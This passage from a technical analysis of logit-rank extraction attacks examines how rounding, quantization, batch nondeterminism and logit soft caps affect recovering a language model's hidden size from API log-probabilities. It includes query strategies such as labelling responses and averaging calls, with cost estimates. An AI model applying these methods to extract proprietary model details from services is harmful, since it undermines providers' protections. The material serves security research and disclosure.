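A service may instead round the logits and then compute the log-probabilities at higher precision. The error then depends on the size of the raw logits, which an outsider can't see. If the logits in the worked example are centred on zero, most of them lie between −4 and 4, where bfloat16 steps are small. Averaging over the steps gives a typical error of 0.0033 and a noise floor of about 1.4. Adding 20 to every logit before rounding raises the floor to nearly 14.7 without changing the underlying probabilities, so two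 models with identical predictions can have noise floors that differ by a factor of ten. Centring the data afterwards removes the added constant but doesn't undo the rounding.

### Rounding before and after the output matrix

Weight quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. It replaces the output matrix W with a slightly different matrix W′ and, because it alters the earlier layers too, replaces the hidden states H with H′. The logits become

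Q = W′H′

The rank is still at most h for any amount of quantization, as long as every prompt passes through the same stored matrix.

Output rounding, by contrast, contributes to the error matrix E. It changes each finished logit separately, so the errors aren't confined to h dimensions. Rounding errors inside the multiplication also contribute to E. To compute one logit, the hardware adds up h products, and each addition may need rounding. GPUs usually keep this running total in float32, so the final conversion to 16 bits causes by far the larger error.

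Carlini and colleagues tested quantization on Llama-7B by comparing the standard 16-bit model with 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with bitsandbytes, a software library that compresses weights. For each version, they collected up to 8,192 logit vectors and computed the singular values. All three versions gave the same hidden size from the same number of queries, and their singular values did not differ meaningfully.

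Carlini and colleagues treat quantization as noise and suggest that it was too weak here to change the logits much, since 8-bit and 4-bit models perform about as well as the original. A stronger reason for the gap to survive is that the structure of the calculation keeps the logits in an h-dimensional subspace, even if quantization ruins the model's predictions. Quantization does tilt that subspace, which matters for anyone trying to recognize a particular model.

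The experiment covers one model and one library, and Carlini and colleagues do not say whether the library compressed the output matrix or only the layers before it. Quantization did not lower the measured rank in Llama-7B, but it might in a model with weaker directions, by weakening some of them further until output rounding hides them.

The result also does not cover 8-bit logits. A common 8-bit floating-point format has only three mantissa bits, so its values between 16 and 32 are 2 apart. The typical error would be 0.58 and the noise floor about 235, higher than the weakest direction of even the evenly used model. These numbers are rough, because the errors would no longer be close to independent with steps as large as the spread of the logits. Even so, 8-bit outputs could hide the gap, which 8-bit weights leave intact.

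Quantized weights may even help an attacker. From the logits alone, an outsider can recover the output matrix only up to an unknown h × h transformation, so infinitely many candidates fit the data. Carlini and colleagues point out that if the true matrix contains only values allowed by a 4-bit or 8-bit format, just one candidate would meet that restriction. Finding it is hard in general, and they leave open whether it is hard for actual models.

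### GPT-2 Small

Limited numerical precision can hide some of a model's dimensions. The attack measured GPT-2 Small's hidden dimension as 757 instead of 768, and the missing directions appeared, very weakly, only in float64, which has 52 mantissa bits. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the model behaves in practice as if it were 757-dimensional, and that the attack had found this effective size.

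It is unclear whether float32 or bfloat16 rounding hid the weak directions. The paper's results table lists GPT-2 Small as a float32 model, but the plot of its hidden states gives the default precision as bfloat16. With 10,000 prompts, GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and logits between 16 and 32, the noise floor would be about 0.0002 in float32 and 12 in bfloat16. Bfloat16 rounding could therefore hide many ordinary weak directions, while a direction would have to be almost unused to be lost in float32.

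The largest-ratio rule could also explain the reading of 757. If the drop before the last eleven model values is larger than the one at position 768, the rule returns 757 even if all eleven are above the noise. The float64 singular values do drop near 757, but this does not show which of the two mechanisms produced the original reading. Printing the singular values between positions 757 and 780 probably would.

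A model's nominal precision is a poor guide to how accurate an estimate of its logit rank will be. The one clear failure was for a model listed as float32, while the estimates for all four float16 models were correct. The weakest directions in the float16 models' logits must have been large enough to detect despite the coarser rounding.

### Why rounding fills the empty directions

Weyl's inequality gives an upper bound on the singular values that rounding creates, but they could still be zero. Work on stochastic rounding gives a lower bound. Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest allowed values, favoring the nearer one so that the result is correct on average. If the allowed values are 0 and 1, it rounds 0.7 to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3.

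*Stochastic Rounding Implicitly Regularizes Tall-and-Thin Matrices* (Dexter, Boutsikas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a two-column matrix whose entries are all 1/2, so its rank is 1. Always rounding 1/2 up turns every entry into 1 and leaves the rank at 1. Stochastic rounding turns each entry into 0 or 1 at random. With eight rows, the two columns come out identical with a probability of only 1/256, and the rank is usually 2.

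They prove more generally that if a matrix has many more rows than columns, stochastic rounding gives it full rank with high probability, however close to rank-deficient it was before. The rounded matrix's smallest singular value is then at least about s√l, where l is the number of rows and s is the standard deviation of the errors in the least noisy column. The exception is a matrix whose entries are already allowed values, since rounding doesn't change it.

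The proof requires extremely tall matrices. A matrix with a million rows can have only about 16 columns, and one of the correction terms becomes small only beyond 10⁵⁰ rows. *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (Ma, Yu and Drineas, 2026) extends the result to matrices with up to a fixed fraction as many columns as rows, but does not give a value for that fraction. To cover the worked example, it would have to be at least 8 per cent.

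Ma and colleagues also show that, for a matrix with a large gap like this one, stochastic rounding raises the singular values after the gap as a group. Apart from smaller correction terms, the sum of their squares grows by at least the total error variance of the least noisy columns, counting one column for each singular value in the group. For the 4,096 values after the gap in the worked example, this gives about 316s each, where s is again the standard deviation of the errors. The theorem therefore supports the earlier estimate for independent noise, which was a nearly flat shelf between 246s and 374s.

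Stochastic rounding is also noisier than rounding to the nearest value. Averaged over all positions between two allowed values, its error is d/√6 instead of d/√12, which raises every floor in the table by about 40 per cent.

Neither theorem covers ordinary rounding, and the example with 1/2 shows why no such guarantee can hold for every matrix. Real logits take irregular values across many steps, so ordinary rounding should behave much like random rounding. A simple simulation with a known output matrix could test this expectation.

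The same effect can occur in the hidden states. Suppose a model never used one of its 4,096 directions in exact arithmetic. Rounding the hidden states to bfloat16 would add small errors with a component in that direction, and the output matrix would carry those errors into the logits. In the worked example, the unused direction would then have a singular value of about 1, which would be detectable in float32 logits but not in bfloat16 logits. Low precision before the output layer could thus help an analyst find the full width, if the logits themselves are precise.

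### When subtraction spreads a rounding error

Analysts usually subtract a number from the scores before counting dimensions, and that number has its own rounding error. If they subtract the same number from many scores, its error affects all of them.

Carlini and colleagues had trouble with low precision when they tried to tell LayerNorm from RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean of the hidden state. Their test subtracts the logits for one prompt from those for all the others. This cancels the constant vector that LayerNorm adds, so the measured width falls to h − 1, while a model with RMSNorm still gives h. The test always worked in 32-bit precision, but at lower precision it worked only after two changes. They subtracted the average logits over all prompts instead of those for a single prompt, and found it helped to compute this average in the lower precision before converting the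 data to 64 bits.

The noise calculation suggests why the first change was necessary. Subtracting a single rounded vector adds the same error to every column. This shared error lies in one direction, with a singular value of s√(nl), or about 28,600s in the worked example. For float16 logits, this is 129, far above the noise floor of 1.8. The test detects LayerNorm by a missing dimension, and the shared error adds one back, so a model with LayerNorm would seem to have RMSNorm. Averaging over 8,192 prompts shrinks the shared error until it can't be distinguished from the noise floor.

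The choice of a reference token can cause the same problem. Subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others removes the constant c but also copies that token's rounding error into every score for the prompt. These errors then form a false dimension about seventy times higher than the floor, which can raise the count to h + 1. Subtracting the mean over the vocabulary afterwards removes this false dimension. The danger is smaller if the service rounds log-probabilities in a floating-point format and the reference is a very likely token, because that token's log-probability is close to zero and its rounding error is tiny.

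### Repeated queries and additional prompts

Averaging repeated measurements usually reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from ordinary rounding. If the true logit is 20.3 and the server computes it the same way each time, every bfloat16 answer is 20.25, and so is the average. With stochastic rounding, about 60 per cent of the answers would be 20.25 and 40 per cent 20.375, so the average would approach 20.3. Averaging can also work if the logit varies, before rounding, by about the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values.

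A logit bias could create such variation deliberately. In this example, bfloat16 switches from 20.25 to 20.375 when the logit passes 20.3125. An analyst who found that a bias of 0.0125 triggers the switch could infer the true value of 20.3, but only if the service added the bias before rounding. Adding it after rounding would not recover the lost digits. Adding a bias of 100 in bfloat16 would also make the errors four times those in the table, because the sums would fall between 64 and 128, where values are 0.5 apart.

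Adding new prompts helps because they bring new rounding errors, but the improvement is slow. For the weak direction with a singular value of 2.1, the signal grows with the square root of the number of prompts, and the critical threshold grows with the fourth root. In bfloat16, the signal reaches the threshold at roughly 580,000 prompts, compared with the 8,192 used in the example. An analyst with a local copy of the model can do far better by computing the logits in float32.

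### What current serving software does

In vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, the logits processor by default applies the output matrix in the same format as the rest of the model, so a bfloat16 model produces bfloat16 logits. An operator can request a float32 output layer, which a comment in the code describes as necessary for consistency between training and serving in reinforcement learning. The option works only when the output matrix itself is unquantized.

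SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a similar option for float32 logits, which is off by default. Also by default, SGLang runs bfloat16 and float16 models in their published formats but runs float32 models in float16, so a model's published format doesn't guarantee the precision of its served scores.

When a user requests log-probabilities, vLLM by default computes them by applying a log-softmax in float32 to the original logits, before any adjustment for temperature or repetition. Using float32 prevents further coarse rounding but cannot restore digits that the output layer has already dropped. A log-probability can therefore have seven or eight digits and still carry rounding error from bfloat16.

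An analyst could detect this rounding from the data. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's for the same prompt removes c and leaves the difference between their logits. If both logits are between 16 and 32, bfloat16 rounding makes this difference a multiple of 0.125, apart from a tiny float32 error. A histogram of such differences would show regular spikes that give the spacing d, from which the analyst could estimate the noise floor without using the singular values. The spacing changes wherever a raw logit crosses a power of two, so the pattern might also reveal the absolute size of the logits, which log-probabilities alone do not show.

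Some models process the logits further, which can add another rounding. Inkling, for example, divides its logits by a fixed number. Its *logits processor* in vLLM normally builds the division into the float32 stage of the matrix multiplication to avoid an extra rounding. When the operator has attached a small add-on to the output matrix, the processor divides the finished logits instead.

A service can also combine 16-bit weights with precise outputs. LayerCast, a modification of vLLM by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in bfloat16 but performs all calculations in float32. The output matrix then contains only bfloat16 values, but the logits have the float32 noise floor, which is about 65,000 times lower than the bfloat16 one.

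These defaults apply to two open programs, and companies that run closed models may use other software or settings. Carlini and colleagues measured five OpenAI models correctly, so the numbers returned for those models must have been precise enough to show the gap. We can't infer from this which format OpenAI used, because a model with strong directions would keep its gap even in bfloat16. The result is also only weak evidence about models released since.

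Even when a service computes in float32, the collection method can make the recovered logits much less precise. Carlini and colleagues got their 23 bits of agreement from an interface that returned five log-probabilities at a time. With only the top log-probability and a restricted bias, they recovered 6.1 bits on average. Bfloat16 has eight significant bits, counting the leading one, so these logits were roughly four times coarser than bfloat16. Their best method without log-probabilities reached 18 bits, much more precise than float16.

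Users have noticed the effects of low precision when running the same model in different programs. In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user running a 1.5-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 reported that vLLM's token probabilities differed from Hugging Face's by 0.006 on average and 0.09 at worst. In another thread, *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user found that such differences almost vanished in float32. These figures cannot be converted into a noise floor because they include errors from every layer of the model, and only errors from the output layer onwards contribute to the floor.

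## When does nondeterminism raise the measured rank?

A server can return slightly different scores each time it receives the same prompt. This variation can raise the measured rank if the analyst assembles each score vector from many calls, as both research groups did when they measured OpenAI's models. It does not raise the rank if each vector comes from a single run of the model, because the logits of any one run lie in the output subspace.

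### Why the same prompt gets different scores

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Yuan and colleagues give an example in bfloat16, where the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In float32, both orders give the same result.

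Language models add up thousands of products for nearly every number they compute, so such differences can arise in many places. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He disputes the popular explanation that answers vary because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the same two matrices were multiplied 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit. He also says that an ordinary run of a language model contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

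The main cause, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is the number of requests the server handles at once. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size. A large batch gives every core enough work to compute whole sums alone. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, compute them on different cores and add the partial results at the end. Very small batches may also use different hardware instructions, which add the terms in another order.

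A user's scores therefore depend on how many unrelated requests the server is processing, an effect called batch-dependent nondeterminism. The server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but no user can see or control that set.

Differences in hardware can also cause nondeterminism. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API gave different answers to identical queries, and suggested that copies of the model might be running on different machines.

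### How much the scores vary

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on generated text by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model. The model always chose its most likely token, so in theory all the answers should have been identical, but the runs produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

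Two runs can produce identical text from different scores, because small changes in the scores often leave the most likely token in first place. Once the runs choose different tokens, the model is continuing two different texts, and the differences grow quickly. Comparing texts is therefore a poor way to judge the errors in a score vector.

The same caution applies to most of the results from Yuan and colleagues. They ran four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave diverging answers to over 90 per cent of the problems in one mathematics set in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. On a harder set of 30 problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation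 of 9 percentage points across the bfloat16 configurations and zero across the float32 ones.

They also tracked the probability of the most likely token before the answers diverged, which is closer to the data used to measure rank. This probability varied more with four GPUs than with two and, surprisingly, more with small batches than with large ones.

In one of their examples, two bfloat16 runs on the same question diverged where the model could continue with "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, both had about 46.65 per cent. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit for "know" was 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run, and the two were equal in the second.

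A difference of 0.125 is exactly one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32. The paper lists three more candidates, "need", "'m" and "'ve". Converted in the same way, they were 22, 24 and 37 steps below "know" in the first run, and 21, 23 and 36 in the second. The simplest explanation is that the logit of "know" fell by one rounding step while the other four stayed the same. Small changes inside the network can thus appear as occasional one-step jumps in coarsely rounded logits.

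Khatri directly measured the changes inside the network across batches of 4, 8 and 16. He also let the models generate 20 tokens after each prompt. The table shows the effect of changing only the batch size. The bfloat16 and float32 figures cover Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and the float16 figures leave out Gemma, which cannot run in that format.

| Format | Typical change in hidden state | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs |
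|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.5% to 1.3% | 2.1% of prompts | 25% of prompts |
| float16 | 0.13% to 0.17% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | 0 to 0.00005% | none | none |

Going from a batch of 4 to a batch of 16 changed the hidden state no more than going from 4 to 8. The rounding noise behaves like a new random draw at each batch size and doesn't steadily build up as batches grow. The changes also grew little with depth, and were typically 1.6 times as large in the deeper layers Khatri sampled as in an early layer.

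These batches were small for a busy commercial service, and the study covers only three fairly small models. But it measures the relevant quantity, how far the hidden state moves between two calls with the same prompt.

### Why assembled vectors leave the output subspace

The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the exact hidden state for a prompt is g, and call c changes it to g + δ_c. As explained earlier, the single-pass vector W(g + δ_c) stays in the output subspace for any δ_c, so such changes cannot raise the rank above h.

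An assembled vector combines several calls. With the reference-token method, the call that covers token i reveals

(wᵢ − wᵣ) · (g + δ_c)

where wᵢ is the row of the output matrix for token i and wᵣ is the row for the reference token. If δ_c is the same in every call, all the entries still belong to one hidden state. If it varies, the entries come from different hidden states, and usually no single hidden state could have produced them all.

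We can check the three-token toy model, with output matrix (3, 2, 1), by hand. For a prompt whose hidden state should be 1, token 1 is the most likely, so we use it as the reference and make one call for each of the other two tokens.

- In the first call, the server computes the hidden state correctly, and token 2 comes out 1 below the reference.
- In the second call, a different batch size changes the hidden state to 1.01, and token 3 comes out 2.02 below the reference instead of 2.

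The assembled vector is (0, −1, −2.02). No hidden state produces this vector, because a hidden state of g gives (0, −g, −2g), where the third entry is exactly twice the second. Either call alone would have given a valid vector, (0, −1, −2) or (0, −1.01, −2.02), if it had revealed both tokens.

A second prompt with a hidden state of 2 and no variation between calls gives (0, −2, −4). Side by side, the two vectors form a matrix with singular values of about 5.01 and 0.008, so its rank is 2 even though the model's hidden state has only one dimension.

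With real models, the limit on the rank rises with the number of calls. Suppose that for every prompt one call reveals the first half of the vocabulary and another call reveals the second half. If W₁ and W₂ are the two halves of the output matrix, the data are

Q = W₁H₁ stacked on top of W₂H₂

where H₁ and H₂ hold the hidden states from the two sets of calls. Each half has rank at most h, so the whole can have rank up to 2h. With 25,000 calls per prompt, the same argument gives a limit far above the number of prompts, so it no longer restricts the rank at all.

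Single-pass vectors avoid a higher measured rank only if every call uses the same output matrix. If a provider runs some copies of a model with 16-bit weights and others with 8-bit weights, the two versions' output matrices differ slightly, so their outputs lie in two slightly different subspaces, which together can span up to 2h dimensions. Varying the order of addition can also change the rounding errors within the output layer, but the errors stay their usual size.

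### The noise floor of assembled vectors

We can estimate the height of the noise floor that these errors create from Khatri's measurements and the worked example. In that example, the hidden size is 4,096, the logits have a standard deviation of 2, and the top of the noise floor is at 407 times the typical error. Khatri found that the changes in the hidden state tend to be largest in the directions where hidden states vary most, so we can reasonably assume that a 1 per cent change in the hidden state changes the logits by about 1 per cent of their standard deviation, or 0.02.

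If each call is an independent draw, an error of 0.02 puts the top of the noise floor at about 8. Logits from the same call share the reference token's error, but this sharing raises the floor only slightly. The table compares this noise floor with the one from output rounding for logits between 16 and 32.

| Format of model and logits | Error between calls | Floor from rounding alone | Floor from varying calls alone | Both together |
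|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | 14.7 | 8 | 17 |
| float16 | 0.003 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

In every row, assembling the vectors raises the floor by a modest factor, because both kinds of error come from the same number format. But if a bfloat16 model has a float32 output layer, the floor is about 0.0002 for single-pass vectors and about 8 for assembled ones, tens of thousands of times higher. The precise output layer is of little use to someone who has to assemble vectors, because the hidden state it receives differs from call to call.

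A floor of 8 or even 17 is far below 209, the smallest singular value of a model that uses its directions evenly. The exact rank of the data rises to the maximum that the number of prompts allows, but the singular values still drop sharply at position h. The numerical rank is therefore correct if the analyst sets the cut-off above the floor.

Nondeterminism can raise the numerical rank when the errors are uneven, because each badly corrupted logit vector can add a false dimension. If a few hundred vectors are badly corrupted and the rest are clean, the singular values drop at h plus the number of corrupted vectors.

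### The gpt-3.5-turbo measurement

This may have happened in the best-known uncertain measurement of a commercial model. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Because the interface gave varying answers, they used a method designed to handle this. The singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

They treated this reading as an upper limit on the hidden size, because corrupted outputs, whether from a fault in their own code or in OpenAI's, could only add dimensions. Since hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two, they guessed 4,096. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a model with a hidden size of 4,096 appear to have one of 4,600.

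The explanation is possible, but it requires a particular pattern of errors. Ordinary variation between calls would affect every assembled vector and create a floor that extends to position 6,000, with no drop near 4,600. A model of width 4,096 would produce a drop there only if between 504 and 554 outputs, about 9 per cent of the total, were bad and any errors in the rest were too small to show.

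Isolated faults would have to be very rare to leave so many outputs free of errors. The data must cover more than 4,650 tokens for the drop to be visible, and the collection method reveals three tokens per call, so each output took over 1,500 calls. If faults occurred at random, fewer than one call in 10,000 could have been faulty. Faults that affect whole prompts are easier to reconcile with the result. The method might, for example, fail to separate the server's different answers for certain prompts. Or a different model might have answered some requests, and each of its outputs could then add a dimension even if it contained no errors.

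The argument from powers of two is weak because LLaMA models have widths such as 5,120 and 6,656, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. These are all multiples of 512, as is 4,608, which lies inside the measured range. A hidden size of 4,608 would explain the measurement without any corrupted outputs.

The 50-position range may count against 4,608. Clean data should produce a drop in the singular values at a single position, as it did for the Pythia models, so if the values really fell gradually over 50 positions, something was blurring them. But the range may only describe how precisely the drop could be located. The upper limit is also not quite strict, because weak directions hidden by noise would make the measured rank too low.

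A random selection of 5,000 of the existing outputs can test the two explanations without new queries. If 9 per cent of the outputs are bad, the selection should contain about 420 to 460 bad ones, and the drop should move to between 4,516 and 4,558. If the model is about 4,608 wide, the drop should stay where it is.

The analyst could also try to reconstruct each output from the others. With clean data, this works for every output once the collection is much larger than the hidden size. A corrupted output can't be reconstructed, because it contains a direction that appears in no other output. Removing all such outputs should move the drop down to the true hidden size.

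Carlini and colleagues do not settle the question, because the two sizes they withheld are for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and Finlayson and colleagues measured a different version. The 4,096 figure is Finlayson and colleagues' own guess, and their paper reports no confirmation from OpenAI.

Carlini and colleagues also had to assemble their vectors from many calls, and the five sizes that OpenAI confirmed show that this need not make the count wrong. Either the answers varied little during their measurements, or the models' weakest directions were still stronger than the resulting noise.

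### Sorting the answers with a label

If a server has only a few distinct answers to a prompt, an analyst can keep them apart. Finlayson and colleagues do this by using the two most likely tokens as a label. Suppose that the service returns the k highest log-probabilities. Each call adds a large bias to only k − 2 tokens, so the response also includes the two most likely tokens, which have no bias. If their log-probabilities in the response are y₁ and y₂, then

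y₁ − y₂ = z₁ − z₂

The shared constant cancels in z₁ − z₂, and the bias on other tokens doesn't affect it, so the difference depends only on the hidden state in that call. Two calls with different labels must have come from different answers.

The analyst sorts the responses by label and repeats the call for each group of tokens until the chosen label appears. All the entries in the finished vector then come from the same hidden state, so the vector lies in the output subspace, as a single-pass vector would. The analyst can choose any of the labels, and the choice can differ between prompts.

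For n equally common answers, a vocabulary of V tokens and k log-probabilities per call, this takes about nV/(k − 2) calls per prompt. With four answers, 100,000 tokens and five log-probabilities per call, that is about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the whole output subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,724 instead of $512.

The label z₁ − z₂ fails if two different answers share the same value. This should be rare with precise logits but common with bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32, because their difference can only be a multiple of 0.125. If the logits change by about 0.02 between calls, each logit has roughly a 13 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring bfloat16 value, and two different answers would share a label about three times in four.

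If a service returns more log-probabilities per call, an analyst can leave extra tokens without a bias and use several differences as the label. This makes accidental matches less likely, but each extra token in the label means one fewer new token per call.

The labelling method also needs an interface where a bias changes the returned log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI removed this effect after they disclosed their attack. An analyst must then use the slower search that relies on the bias alone. Responses in that search contain only a token, without log-probabilities, so they provide no label.

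Varying answers are harder to handle in such a search. Each response shows that one token's logit plus its bias was at least as high as every other token's. The search combines many of these comparisons on the assumption that they all describe the same logits. If the hidden state changes between calls, some comparisons may contradict one another. Their best method recovers 18 bits per logit when the answers are stable, but changes of 0.02 between calls would leave only the first few bits reliable. An analyst could adapt the search by repeating each query and looking for the bias at which two tokens are returned equally often.

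### When averaging helps

Averaging repeated calls is the alternative when the server has too many distinct answers to sort. It works because logits depend linearly on the hidden state. The average of many values of (wᵢ − wᵣ) · (g + δ_c) approaches

(wᵢ − wᵣ) · (g + δ̄)

where δ̄ is the average change in the hidden state. As long as δ̄ is the same for every token, the averaged entries all belong to the single hidden state g + δ̄, and the vector returns to the output subspace. The average change does not have to be zero.

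This requires averaging the differences between log-probabilities. Averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm does not work, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

Averaging divides the error by the square root of the number of repetitions. In the worked example, sixteen calls per group of tokens would lower the typical error from 0.02 to 0.005 and the floor from 8 to 2. If there were only four distinct answers, labelling would remove the error completely with about five times the original number of calls. Averaging would be the better choice for a hundred distinct answers, because labelling would then need well over a hundred times the original number.

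The repeated calls also have to sample the same mixture of server conditions for every token. If an analyst read half of the vocabulary at night, when batches are small, and the other half during the day, the two halves would have different average hidden states, and repeating the calls would not remove the difference. Calling the token groups in random order over the whole collection period avoids this.

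Averaging repeated calls does little to reduce the error from rounding outputs to bfloat16, because the logits here vary between calls by only about a sixth of a rounding step. Once this variation is well below the rounding error, the analyst gains more from new prompts than from repeating old ones.

### Servers that give the same answer every time

Providers can remove batch-dependent nondeterminism with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three kinds of operation that need them. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

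The guarantee reduces speed because the software can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab reports a speed loss of about 20 per cent for matrix multiplication. In a test with 1,000 requests to the smaller Qwen-3-8B on one GPU, the standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimized software.

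The post came with a demonstration for vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that SGLang added later that month, building on the same work. An outsider can check for such a mode by sending the same query many times, in both busy and quiet periods, and comparing the log-probabilities. The load needs to vary because even an ordinary server may return identical values while its load stays constant.

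Running the model in float32 also reduces the variation. The order of the additions can still change, but the resulting differences are tiny. In Khatri's float32 runs, at least 99.9 per cent of the hidden states that Llama and Qwen computed for the prompts were identical to the last bit across batch sizes. Gemma's differed, but only at the level of float32 rounding. However, Yuan and colleagues estimate that full float32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their LayerCast method uses 34 per cent less memory than full float32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4 per cent.

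Batch-invariant kernels make a vector assembled from separate calls equivalent to a single-pass vector only if all the calls run on the same kind of machine. Thinking Machines Lab warns that results may differ between GPU models or software versions. A provider that spreads requests over several types of hardware could therefore return a few distinct answers per prompt, the situation in which labelling works best.

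## What changes when the output layer caps its logits?

The method of Carlini and colleagues assumes that a model's logits are the product of its output matrix and its hidden state. Some models then pass this product through a soft cap, a function that squeezes every logit into a fixed range. The capped logits no longer lie in an h-dimensional subspace, and their exact rank can rise as far as the size of the data matrix allows. The drop in singular values at position h can still be visible if most logits are small compared with the cap. Nobody appears to have published a rank test on a model that caps its final logits, so the effects described here are derived or estimated, not measured.

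### How a soft cap works

Google DeepMind gives the usual formula in *Gemma 2* (2024), its report on a family of open models. Each raw logit z becomes

y = c · tanh(z/c)

where c is the cap. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and is almost a straight line near zero. Small logits therefore barely change, while large ones approach c or −c without reaching it. Gemma 2 uses c = 30 for its final logits. The last column of the table compares the resulting shift with the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 values at that size.

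| Raw logit | Capped logit | Shift | Shift in bfloat16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.997 | 0.003 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 13.86 | 1.14 | 18 |
| 25 | 20.47 | 4.53 | 36 |
| 42 | 26.56 | 15.44 | 124 |

The cap changes a logit of 2 by less than rounding does, but it changes a logit of 25 by far more than any rounding error.

Developers add the cap to keep training stable. Because tanh flattens out, raising an already large logit has less and less effect on the output, which discourages runaway values. The cap never changes the order of the tokens, so the most likely token stays the same. But it does limit the difference between any two tokens' logits, to at most 60 when c = 30.

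Gemma 2 also applies a cap of 50 inside its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. That cap acts before the output layer, so on its own it leaves the output subspace linear and the limit of h unchanged.

### Which models cap their final logits

All three Gemma 2 models, with hidden sizes of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608, cap their final logits at 30. The same cap appears in the default configuration of Gemma 3n, a 2025 model family from Google, and in the configuration files of several Gemma 4 models from 2026, including 26B-A4B, whose hidden size is 2,816.

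A technical report may not mention the cap. The architecture section of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the normalization methods but not the final cap, so anyone measuring an open model should check its configuration file or code. The result also depends on the software running the model, because a program that ignores the cap returns the raw logits, which still have rank h. The developers of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models locally, had to add code to read the cap setting for Gemma 4.

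Limite 1B, a small mathematics model, uses a different curve. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, give its output as

y = 23 · σ((z + 5)/7.5)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. They say that the cap makes training more stable, and they took it from the modded-nanogpt speedrun, a public effort to train a small model as fast as possible. The formula looks unlike Gemma's, but it equals 11.5 + 11.5 · tanh((z + 5)/15). The constant 11.5 cancels in the softmax, which leaves a tanh curve centred on −5. This curve bends twice as early as Gemma's, because it divides by 15 instead of 30.

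Outsiders usually can't look up whether a closed model caps its logits. The linear method gave correct readings for the five OpenAI models whose sizes the company confirmed, so those models either had no cap or had one too weak to hide the gap.

### Why the rank rises

The toy model with output matrix (3, 2, 1) shows the effect. Suppose we cap its logits with c = 3. The hidden states 1, 2 and 3 then give these outputs:

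| Hidden state | Raw logits | Capped logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (2.28, 1.75, 0.96) |
| 2 | (6, 4, 2) | (2.89, 2.61, 1.75) |
| 3 | (9, 6, 3) | (2.99, 2.89, 2.28) |

The raw vectors have rank 1, but the capped vectors have rank 3, the maximum for three tokens. The capped vectors still depend on a single number, so they lie on a curve, but this curve spans all three dimensions. The rank of a curved set can therefore be much larger than the number of quantities that vary.

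To see what happens in larger models, we can expand the cap as a series:

y = z − z³/(3c²) + 2z⁵/(15c⁴) − …

This series converges only for logits smaller in size than about 1.57c, or 47 when c is 30. The first term has rank h at most. The second contains the cube of every logit, and cubing creates new directions. With a hidden size of 2, a token's logit is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, and its cube is

w₁³g₁³ + 3w₁²w₂g₁²g₂ + 3w₁w₂²g₁g₂² + w₂³g₂³

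Each of the four terms is a number that depends only on the token times a number that depends only on the prompt, so each can contribute one dimension. In general, there is one term for every way to choose three of the h entries with repetition allowed, which makes

h(h + 1)(h + 2)/6

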